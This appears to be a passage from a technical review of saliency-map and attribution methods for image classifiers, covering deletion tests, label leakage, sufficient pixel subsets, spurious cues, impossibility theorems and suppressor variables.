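| 99.71% | 55.0% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 53.7% | 53.1% | 44.1% |

Keeping only two pixels chosen by the signed gradient gave 99.5% accuracy, while keeping two random pixels gave 55.0%. In the examples Subramanian and colleagues show, the two remaining pixels are white, and they lie near the centre when the digit is a one and away from it when the digit is a zero.

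The improvement over whole images is tiny here. The networks already scored 99.95% (the main text gives 99.99%), so a perfect score means fixing about one error in some 2,100 test images. Results for all ten digits make a stronger case. Networks that scored 99.03% on whole images gave the following accuracies when the lowest-ranked pixels went first:

| Pixels removed | Random | Absolute | Signed | × input |
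|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 73.0% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 77.2% | 89.2% | 98.4% |
| 99.71% | 11.9% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Removing 10% of the pixels by signed gradient cut the error rate from 0.97% to about 0.4%. With 70% of the pixels removed by gradient × input, accuracy was 99.3%, still higher than with the whole image. Masking by absolute values never clearly improved on the whole image. Two pixels were far too few to distinguish ten digits.

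Subramanian and colleagues saw similar behaviour in networks that detect singing in audio recordings. Removing the lowest-ranked parts of the sound improved performance at some levels of removal, so the effect isn't limited to handwritten digits.

The value used to fill the removed pixels also mattered. Using the darkest value in the image instead of the dataset's average lowered accuracy on two pixels from 99.5% to 78.7%. Using the brightest value reversed the ranking, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels reduced accuracy and removing the highest-ranked ones preserved it.

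Subramanian and colleagues show an image of a 1 that the network recognised when dark fill replaced its lowest-ranked pixels or white fill replaced its highest-ranked ones, but misread when the two fills were swapped. They suggest that the most important factor is whether the digit's edges survive, but the gradient's sign predicts all four outcomes without reference to edges, as it did in the earlier tests of black and white deletion.

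### Label leakage

The correct label went into these masks, and this probably explains how masked images could beat whole ones. Label leakage means that a mask reveals the class it was computed for through its selection of pixels. With two classes, let d be the score for class 1 minus the score for class 0, and let p be the probability of class 1. The gradient of the loss is

−(1 − p)∇d if the correct label is 1

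p∇d if the correct label is 0

The two gradients point in opposite directions, so changing the label reverses the signed ranking. A mask that removes the lowest-ranked pixels therefore removes evidence against whichever answer is correct.

For example, a classifier might choose class 1 when pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2, and class 0 otherwise. For an image with pixel values of 0.5 and 0.6, it chooses class 0. If the correct label is 1, pixel 2 ranks lowest, and turning it black makes the classifier choose class 1. If the correct label is 0, pixel 1 is turned black instead, and the classifier still chooses class 0. As long as neither pixel is black to begin with, accuracy on masked images would be 100% even if the labels were assigned at random.

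Leakage also explains why removing the highest-ranked pixels gave accuracies as low as 20% on a two-class task. Removing the evidence for both classes would reduce accuracy only to chance, about 50%, but these masks removed the evidence for the correct class and left the evidence for the wrong one.

The correct label doesn't explain the whole result, though. In a two-class network, the absolute gradients for the two labels differ only by a constant factor, so they rank the pixels in the same order. Two pixels from that ranking still gave 97.5%. The correct label probably accounts for the gain over whole images, but a mask computed from the image alone can evidently preserve most of the information in the network's original prediction.

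### Using the true or the predicted class

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, set out what leakage can and can't do in three lemmas, or short proven results. In words:

1. A method that uses the true label can select features that make the label look more probable, on average, than all the features together do.
2. A method that doesn't use the true label can't do this on average.
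3. A method that explains the predicted class can still make that class look too probable for some inputs.

Their proof of the first lemma uses two features. The first, x₁, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The label is 1 with probability (x₁ + 0.5)/2. The method shows one feature and hides the other, and it shows x₁ only when x₁ supports the true label.

Hiding x₁ by this method can raise the true label's probability but never lower it. If x₁ is 0.2 and the label is 1, the full input gives the label a probability of (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35. The method hides x₁ because it counts against the label, and the probability rises to 0.5 even though x₁ is the only useful feature. If the label is 0, the method shows x₁, and the label's probability stays at 0.65.

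The method's selection raises the accuracy of the best possible guess from 62.5% with the full input to 81%, because a visible x₁ always indicates the true label. A network retrained on these selections could learn this rule and predict the label with full confidence whenever x₁ was visible.

The second lemma holds because a selection computed from the input can't contain information about the label that the input lacks. The lemma assumes an evaluator that gives the correct probabilities for any set of features. A real classifier makes mistakes, and a mask might fix some of them by removing a distraction, so a small gain over the whole image isn't proof of leakage.

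Using the predicted class therefore removes the unfair advantage, but the mask is still one-sided. Suppose one region of an image raises the score difference in favour of "dog" by 2 and another lowers it by 1.6. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.60 for the whole image and 0.88 when the mask keeps only the first region. The prediction is the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but a person who saw only the masked image would be too confident in the prediction. When the prediction is wrong, such a mask raises the probability of the wrong class.

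Jethani and colleagues tested seven methods on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, when the methods used the true label, many made it look more probable from a subset of features than from the full input. Their alternative selects features that keep every class's probability close to its value for the full input, which preserves evidence both for and against the label.

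This approach mostly avoided the excess, but it wasn't consistently better than the other methods once they used the predicted class. On the retina photographs, the best version had an average log-likelihood of −1.400, compared with −1.443 for Integrated Gradients and −1.988 for Grad-CAM (closer to zero is better). On the discharge notes, LIME was among the best methods. Jethani and colleagues also see a use for maps of a single class if the class is the same for every input, such as when a chemist wants to know which parts of molecules make them active against a bacterium.

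### Masks that encode the answer

A mask can carry information separate from the values of the pixels it keeps. For example, a method could keep only the top left pixel of every dog photograph and only the bottom right pixel of every cat photograph. The position of the pixel would then identify the animal even if its value were useless.

A sign mask can behave much like this. In a linear classifier with two classes, the sign mask of the score difference for one class always keeps the pixels with positive weights, whatever the image, and the mask for the other class keeps those with negative weights. The positions of the removed pixels therefore identify the class, and a network retrained on images masked for their true labels could reach perfect accuracy from those positions alone.

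*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposed EVAL-X, a test to catch such masks. The test trains one evaluator to predict the label from random subsets of the input. Random holes carry no information about the label, so learning a code based on their positions wouldn't improve the evaluator's predictions. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed that this isn't a complete defence. On movie reviews, selections of ten word tokens, built using only the model's predicted labels, scored 83.7% on EVAL-X, compared with the model's 92.5% accuracy on the full reviews.

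*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem generally. Roughly, a selection encodes the label if knowing which features were selected helps to predict the label even when their values are already known. In the dog and cat example, all the information about the label comes from the position. In the example with x₁, a value of 0.2 gives label 0 a probability of 0.65, but also knowing that the method selected that feature makes label 0 certain.

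Puli and colleagues prove that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X reliably ranks selections without encoding above selections with it; their score, STRIPE-X, does. They used STRIPE-X to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of movie reviews.

Ordinary saliency methods can also encode information, though they weren't designed to. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested them on logic problems with known answers. Several methods, including Integrated Gradients, rarely passed information through the removed inputs on simple problems, but masks did so consistently on problems built around "exactly one of these is true".

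### What a sound test needs

The mask should come from the predicted class, or from one class fixed for all images, and the program that makes it should never have access to the correct labels of the test images. Repeating the test with the true label is a useful check. If accuracy rises sharply, the labels are probably leaking through the mask.

The evaluator, the network that scores the masked images, should have been trained on random masks that resemble the ones under test, since training on missing squares may not prepare it for thousands of missing single pixels. One could train the evaluator to reproduce the original classifier's probabilities instead of the labels, so that the test remains about that classifier. Jethani and colleagues also checked that their evaluators did as well as the original models on complete inputs.

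The baseline should be a random mask that removes the same number of pixels as the real mask and is about as clumped, because scattered and solid holes have very different effects. Applying each image's mask to a different image of the same class can provide such a baseline, since it preserves the shape of the holes and any information about the class that they contain. If the real mask does no better than the mask from another image, its fit to the particular image contributes nothing.

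Finally, the test should use several fills, including one darker and one lighter than most of the image, and the evaluator should be trained with all of them.

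## Whether the selected pixels are the ones people mean

Suppose a network recognises boats by their hulls or by the water around them. Its output is min(h + w, 1), where h is the evidence from the hull and w is the evidence from the water, and in a given image both equal 1. The network uses both, since its output can depend on either. Each is also enough for the prediction, because the output stays at 1 without the other. But a person asked to mark the boat would mark only the hull. "Relevant" pixels can therefore mean those the network uses, those that are enough for the prediction, or those that show the boat, and a mask that is right in one sense can be wrong in another.

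Deletion tests mostly measure which pixels a network uses, while the Pointing Game measures whether the selected pixels agree with people's judgment. The two differ most in experiments that look for pixels sufficient for the network's prediction.

### Searching for pixels that suffice

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence in its predicted class above a chosen threshold when all the other pixels are set to the average colour.

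For CIFAR-10, whose images have only 1,024 pixels, they used an existing search called SIS (sufficient input subsets). It tries removing each remaining pixel, removes the one whose loss hurts the prediction least, and repeats until nothing is left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. For one ImageNet photograph of 299 × 299 pixels, this would take about 4 billion runs of the network, so Carter and colleagues developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS:

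1. Give every pixel a removal value M, which is 0 while the pixel is visible and 1 once it is gone.
2. Differentiate the confidence f(x ⊙ (1 − M)) with respect to all the removal values in one backward pass.
3. Remove the k visible pixels with the highest derivatives, since removing them should raise the confidence most or lower it least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the partly masked image until no pixels remain.
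5. Restore the batches in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

The derivative in step 2 is the pixel's gradient × input with the sign reversed, summed over the three colours. The search therefore repeatedly removes the pixels with the lowest gradient × input and recomputes it for the rest. With k = 100, as in the ImageNet experiments, one photograph takes 895 backward passes. The final set always reaches the threshold but may be larger than the one the slower search would find.

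In the earlier four-pixel example with black fill, the gradient × input values were 1.8, −0.8, 0.05 and 0. Removing one pixel at a time removes them in the order 2, 4, 3, 1. Restoring only pixel 1 then gives a score of 1.8, which is enough if the score has to reach 1. This is higher than the whole image's score of 1.05 because pixel 2, which counted against the class, is still removed.

### Full accuracy on 5% of the pixels

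The table gives networks' percent accuracy on images that keep only 5% of their pixels for CIFAR-10 or 10% for ImageNet. The one-pixel-at-a-time search selected the CIFAR-10 pixels, and Batched Gradient SIS selected the ImageNet pixels. The last two columns give the accuracy of new networks trained only on images masked the same way.

| Network and dataset | Whole images | Selected pixels | Random pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
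|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

The CIFAR-10 networks kept nearly all their accuracy on about 51 pixels per image, and on average they were slightly more confident than on whole images. They typically reached 99% confidence with only 22 to 26 pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the image for 90% confidence. The share varied by class, from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound".

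People usually can't classify an image from a small subset of its pixels selected this way. Carter and colleagues showed four people 100 masked CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently when whole. The subsets came from earlier versions of the three networks. People's accuracy averaged 19.2% with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on whole images.

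Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels sufficient for the classification were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table, and in pictures of traffic lights, they were in the sky.

Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the sufficient pixels were concentrated along the borders, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The search method may explain part of this pattern. On CIFAR-10, Batched Gradient SIS also favoured the edges, while the slower search mostly didn't. For ResNet20, the slower search did select a cluster of pixels along the bottom edge, but the cluster moved towards the centre when the search broke ties between equally good pixels at random. Both searches find sets that suffice, but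 an image can have many such sets, and the method determines which one is found.

### Whether the subsets carry real information

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on masked images, and these networks could then classify masked test images they had never seen. This would be impossible if the pixel subsets contained no regularities linked to the class, so Carter and colleagues argue that the original networks are not simply overconfident on strange images. Subsets from one architecture also worked for training another.

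However, the choice of pixels could have passed the first network's predictions on to the new networks, as in the earlier examples of label leakage. The search examined each whole test image and kept the pixels that supported the predicted class. The results fit this explanation closely. New networks of three architectures, trained on subsets from a ResNet20, all scored 92.5%, the same as the ResNet20. A new ResNet20 trained on subsets from a ResNet18 scored 94.9%, more than a ResNet20 achieves on whole images. Hiding 95% of a picture adds no information about its label, so the improvement probably came from the more accurate ResNet18's predictions.

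Random pixels can't leak a prediction, so the last column of the table is better evidence. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, new networks classified about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy on random pixels, only 7 points less than on selected ones. When any of its top five guesses counts, it did slightly better on random pixels, at 85.4% compared with 83.7%. Sparse pixels therefore carry information about the class, but less than the near-perfect results on selected pixels suggest.

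Other networks trained on whole images rarely classify the subsets correctly. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights scored 25.8%, a ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 scored 27.5%. These scores are not far above the 19.2% that people scored.

Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 allows many different rules that classify whole images equally well, and that each network learns its own. The search probably exaggerates the differences between networks. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, and the search picks a combination that suits how one network reacts to an image with most of its pixels masked. Training on whole images does little to make two networks react similarly to masked images. A new network trained on the subsets doesn't have this problem,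 because it can learn what the selected pixels have in common.

A sufficient subset of pixels that leaves out the object shows that a network can reach its prediction without the object, but not that it ignores the object when it is visible. For example, a network that labels a photograph of open water "boat" may still use the hull when there is one in the image.

Subset size may still be informative about a network. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them, which would normally mean more pixels were needed. Averaging several networks made the subsets larger, presumably because the pixels then had to be sufficient for all of them. Randomly dropping a fifth of the input pixels, in training and testing, also made them larger. Dropping pixels lowered a ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images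 from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%. Neither remedy eliminated the problem. Carter and colleagues also found similar subsets for an adversarially trained network and a vision transformer.

### Gradients on images with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in a photograph. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* avoids this problem with a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information about the class.

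Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block almost never changed a prediction. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

The paper's explanation is feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. A test of this explanation used images in which the digit was always in the top block. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on these images highlighted only the digit.

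A simpler dataset, in which each example has ten numbers, shows the mechanism. One of the first five numbers is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always right, but its gradient is 1 at all five places, regardless of which one holds the nonzero number. The paper proves that a very wide network with one hidden layer can end up with the same kind of gradient even though it could represent a more selective rule.

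The gradient is correct here, because a small increase at any of the five places would raise the score. Gradient × input would pick out the place with the evidence, since the input is zero at the others. It would help less in BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block has bright lines too.

The same example suggests why adversarial training helps. If an attacker can change every number by 0.35, the sum can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, and the classifier fails. A robust classifier has to ignore small values, for example by using

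Σ_i [ReLU(x_i − 0.5) − ReLU(−x_i − 0.5)]

over the first five numbers. This rule survives every such attack, and its gradient is 1 at the informative place and zero everywhere else.

The paper also compared two sets of retrained networks, one given only the pixels with the largest absolute gradients and the other only those with the smallest. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients worked better. Clumping could explain part of the first result, as with ROAR, but BlockMNIST supports the same conclusion without that complication.

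### Looking for cues nobody suspects

The standard argument for saliency maps uses examples like the hospital tag in the chest radiographs at the start, where the map showed a shortcut that could not be seen from the network's accuracy. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well this works when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used knee radiographs, photographs of dogs, and hand radiographs from which a network estimates bone age. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

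Each network was then tested by adding the cue to images without it. A network counted as relying on the cue if its prediction switched to the associated class for more than 85% of those images, and as normal if it switched for fewer than 10%.

The table compares gradient maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. All the test images contained the tag.

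| Task | Gradient, network uses the tag | Gradient, network ignores the tag | Guided backpropagation, network uses the tag | Guided backpropagation, network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they highlighted it nearly as strongly when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the network that ignored it. All the methods did badly on the blurred background, which has no obvious shape to highlight.

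If the user has no images with the cue, the map cannot highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of normal and cue-reliant networks on clean images and found no reliable sign of reliance on the cue. The gradient maps differed, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, but two normal networks can also have quite different gradients.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation on this task. But even if the maps of clean and faulty networks differ measurably, someone with only one network has to recognise the fault without a clean network to compare it with.

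Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. For networks that relied on a cue, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It stayed at 3 when people knew which cues to watch for. The only group to reject the faulty networks, with a median of 2, knew about the possible cues and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept.

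### Planted triggers and the blank image

In a 2023 benchmark, Stephen Casper and colleagues planted triggers in networks, so that a small pattern in an image caused a chosen prediction. They measured the average absolute difference per pixel between the maps from 16 attribution methods and masks of the trigger's true position. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank map.

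Comparison with a blank map makes the maps look worse than they are. Suppose the trigger covers 4% of the image. A blank map then has an average error of 0.04. A map with a value of 1 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has a larger error, 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, even though anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. But a map that marks a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else has a smaller error than the blank map, so this is a low standard for a mask meant to be precise. If a map does worse than the blank one, its values spread well beyond the trigger, and a low threshold would keep much of that excess.

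### A watermark that stands out in every network

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at false alarms by training networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

The networks learned different things. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. Networks trained with the misleading watermark scored 92.3% on similar images but 79.0% when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the balanced images scored about 89% on both sets.

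The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and four other methods, using absolute values. In all three conditions, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was visible and about average importance when it wasn't. The watermark's presence explained 42% to 72% of the variation in importance, depending on the method and the networks compared. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%.

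Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow conspicuous features of the test image, largely independently of the model. The maps do seem to follow such features, but the claim of independence goes too far. Watermarks affected even the networks trained without them, which scored 89.8% on clean images and 87.1% when half of the images had a watermark. A map that marks the watermark could therefore be accurate about the network's sensitivity and still be useless for telling whether the network relies on the watermark as a shortcut or is merely disturbed by it.

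The choice of baseline explains another part of the result. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, Integrated Gradients gave the watermark less importance than before in the networks that had seen watermarks in training. This happens because the method multiplies by the pixel's value when the baseline is zero, as in the earlier MNIST example with two encodings. They didn't test the plain gradient, which doesn't multiply by the pixel's value.

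### Different networks with the same attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some failures don't depend on the quality of the experiment. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. A method is linear in the paper's sense if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the same value as it would if its function were the whole model.

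When a function has only one input, completeness alone determines that input's attribution, which is f(x) − f(b). The table shows four functions at x = 1 with a baseline of 0.

| Function | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Falls to −1 at x = 0.5, then rises to 0 | 0 | 2 |

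The first three have the same attribution, although a slight increase in the input raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. The fourth has an attribution of zero, but its output changes strongly with the input. The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. For any two ways a network might behave near an example, there are two networks, one behaving each way, that receive the same attribution for a given input. A test based only on that attribution therefore can't be guaranteed to distinguish the two behaviors better than random guessing.

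The theorem applies to two practical tasks. One, called recourse, is to decide whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. The other is to determine whether an input, such as a watermark on a radiograph, affects the output at all. For the theorem to apply, the class of models must be rich enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions (neural networks are), and the baseline must lie outside the range of changes being considered.

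The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliably detects whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change. It also doesn't apply to changes that reach the baseline, such as masking when the fill and the baseline are the same. In the table, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the effect of resetting the input to 0. With several inputs it can fail to match that effect, as it did for the minimum of two numbers.

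The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks may not be this unfavourable, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. On tabular data, such as wine measurements, the gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than guessing, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP rarely did. On MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and CIFAR-10, every method, including the plain gradient, did about as well as guessing.

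That is a poor result for a sign mask, because one of the tasks was to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output. The result seems to conflict with the deletion experiments of Llorente and colleagues, where the sign did predict the effect of turning pixels black. But those experiments changed many pixels at once, and a weak tendency in each pixel can add up to a clear effect. A single pixel's effect may also be too small to measure well.

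Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. According to their formula, five random trials detect such a response 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For ten pixels that might matter only in combination, the same approach needs about 20,000 trials, so it is better for testing a specific hypothesis than for searching a whole image.

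*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof was checked by computer in Lean. If two pixels carry the same information, one good network may rely more on the first and another on the second. A faithful ranking then has to differ between the networks, and a stable one has to leave the two pixels unranked or be wrong about one of the networks. Like the noise between training runs, this matters mainly to people who use a network to learn about the data.

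### Pixels that cancel out noise

A network can also benefit from an input that contains no information about the class, like the pure noise feature in the discussion of ROAR. Such an input is called a suppressor variable, and it helps only by cancelling noise in another input. For example, pixel 1 of a photograph might show an object through glare while pixel 2 shows only the glare. If the object's brightness is 0.2 and the glare adds 0.5, the pixels are 0.7 and 0.5, and the classifier s = x₁ − x₂ recovers 0.2.

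The gradient is (1, −1), so a magnitude mask ranks the two pixels equally and a sign mask keeps only pixel 1. Filling pixel 2 with black changes the score from 0.2 to 0.7, so pixel 2 counts as important in a deletion test. It does matter to the classifier, but a person asked to mark the object would leave it out.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) regards this as a basic flaw in current methods. It argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all fail this requirement, and deletion tests give them higher scores for it. Age might be a suppressor, for example, if a disease affects blood pressure and a model uses age only to work out what blood pressure is normal. A doctor who saw age highlighted could wrongly conclude that it predicts the disease.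 In photographs, lighting, weather or something in front of the object could also be suppressors.

The requirement is reasonable for someone studying the disease, but it conflicts with the aim of describing the model. A mask without pixel 2 would meet Haufe and colleagues' requirement but give the wrong score. They acknowledge that different users need different information and that no single method can provide all of it.

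Their alternative, Pattern, measures how each input varies with the model's output across the data. In the example, the output equals the object's brightness, which is unrelated to the glare, so pixel 2 gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It starts from a linear approximation near one input, such as the gradient, and corrects the weights using the relationships in the data. PatternLocal marked fewer uninformative inputs than other methods on a benchmark of artificial images with known answers.

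It is unclear how much suppressors matter for ordinary photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods failed to reject them in artificial data, but described their practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between applications.

### Narrower uses and medical images

Most people who still find saliency maps useful make narrower claims for them. Adebayo and colleagues say a map can help confirm that a network relies on a visible cue the user already suspects. The user needs images that contain the cue and should compute the map for the class the cue favours. Because maps can give false alarms, the user should then add the cue to other images and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues verified their own networks this way. The test works without a map, but a map can suggest which cue to test.

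Some methods, such as MaskTune and gradient-guided cropping, use the map only to find a region worth hiding or enlarging, so it doesn't have to be a correct explanation. The resulting accuracy shows whether the region was well chosen.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review more than 100 studies of tissue images in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They distinguish causal validity from causability. A highlighted region has causal validity if changing it changes the prediction, and causability if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. They consider both necessary for clinical trust, and warn that gradient maps can vary with the scanner, the tissue stain and the hospital.

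Specialists disagree about how much explanations should count. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts that treated accuracy and reliability on new patients as essential for AI-based tests, and explanations as recommended but not mandatory. Innani and colleagues themselves say explanations aren't always necessary but contribute strongly to trust, especially for new tools and high-stakes decisions. One of their examples of low causability is a map that highlights the edge of a slide. If covering the edge also changes the diagnosis, the map has correctly shown that the model relies on the edge, and the hospital has found a fault in the model.
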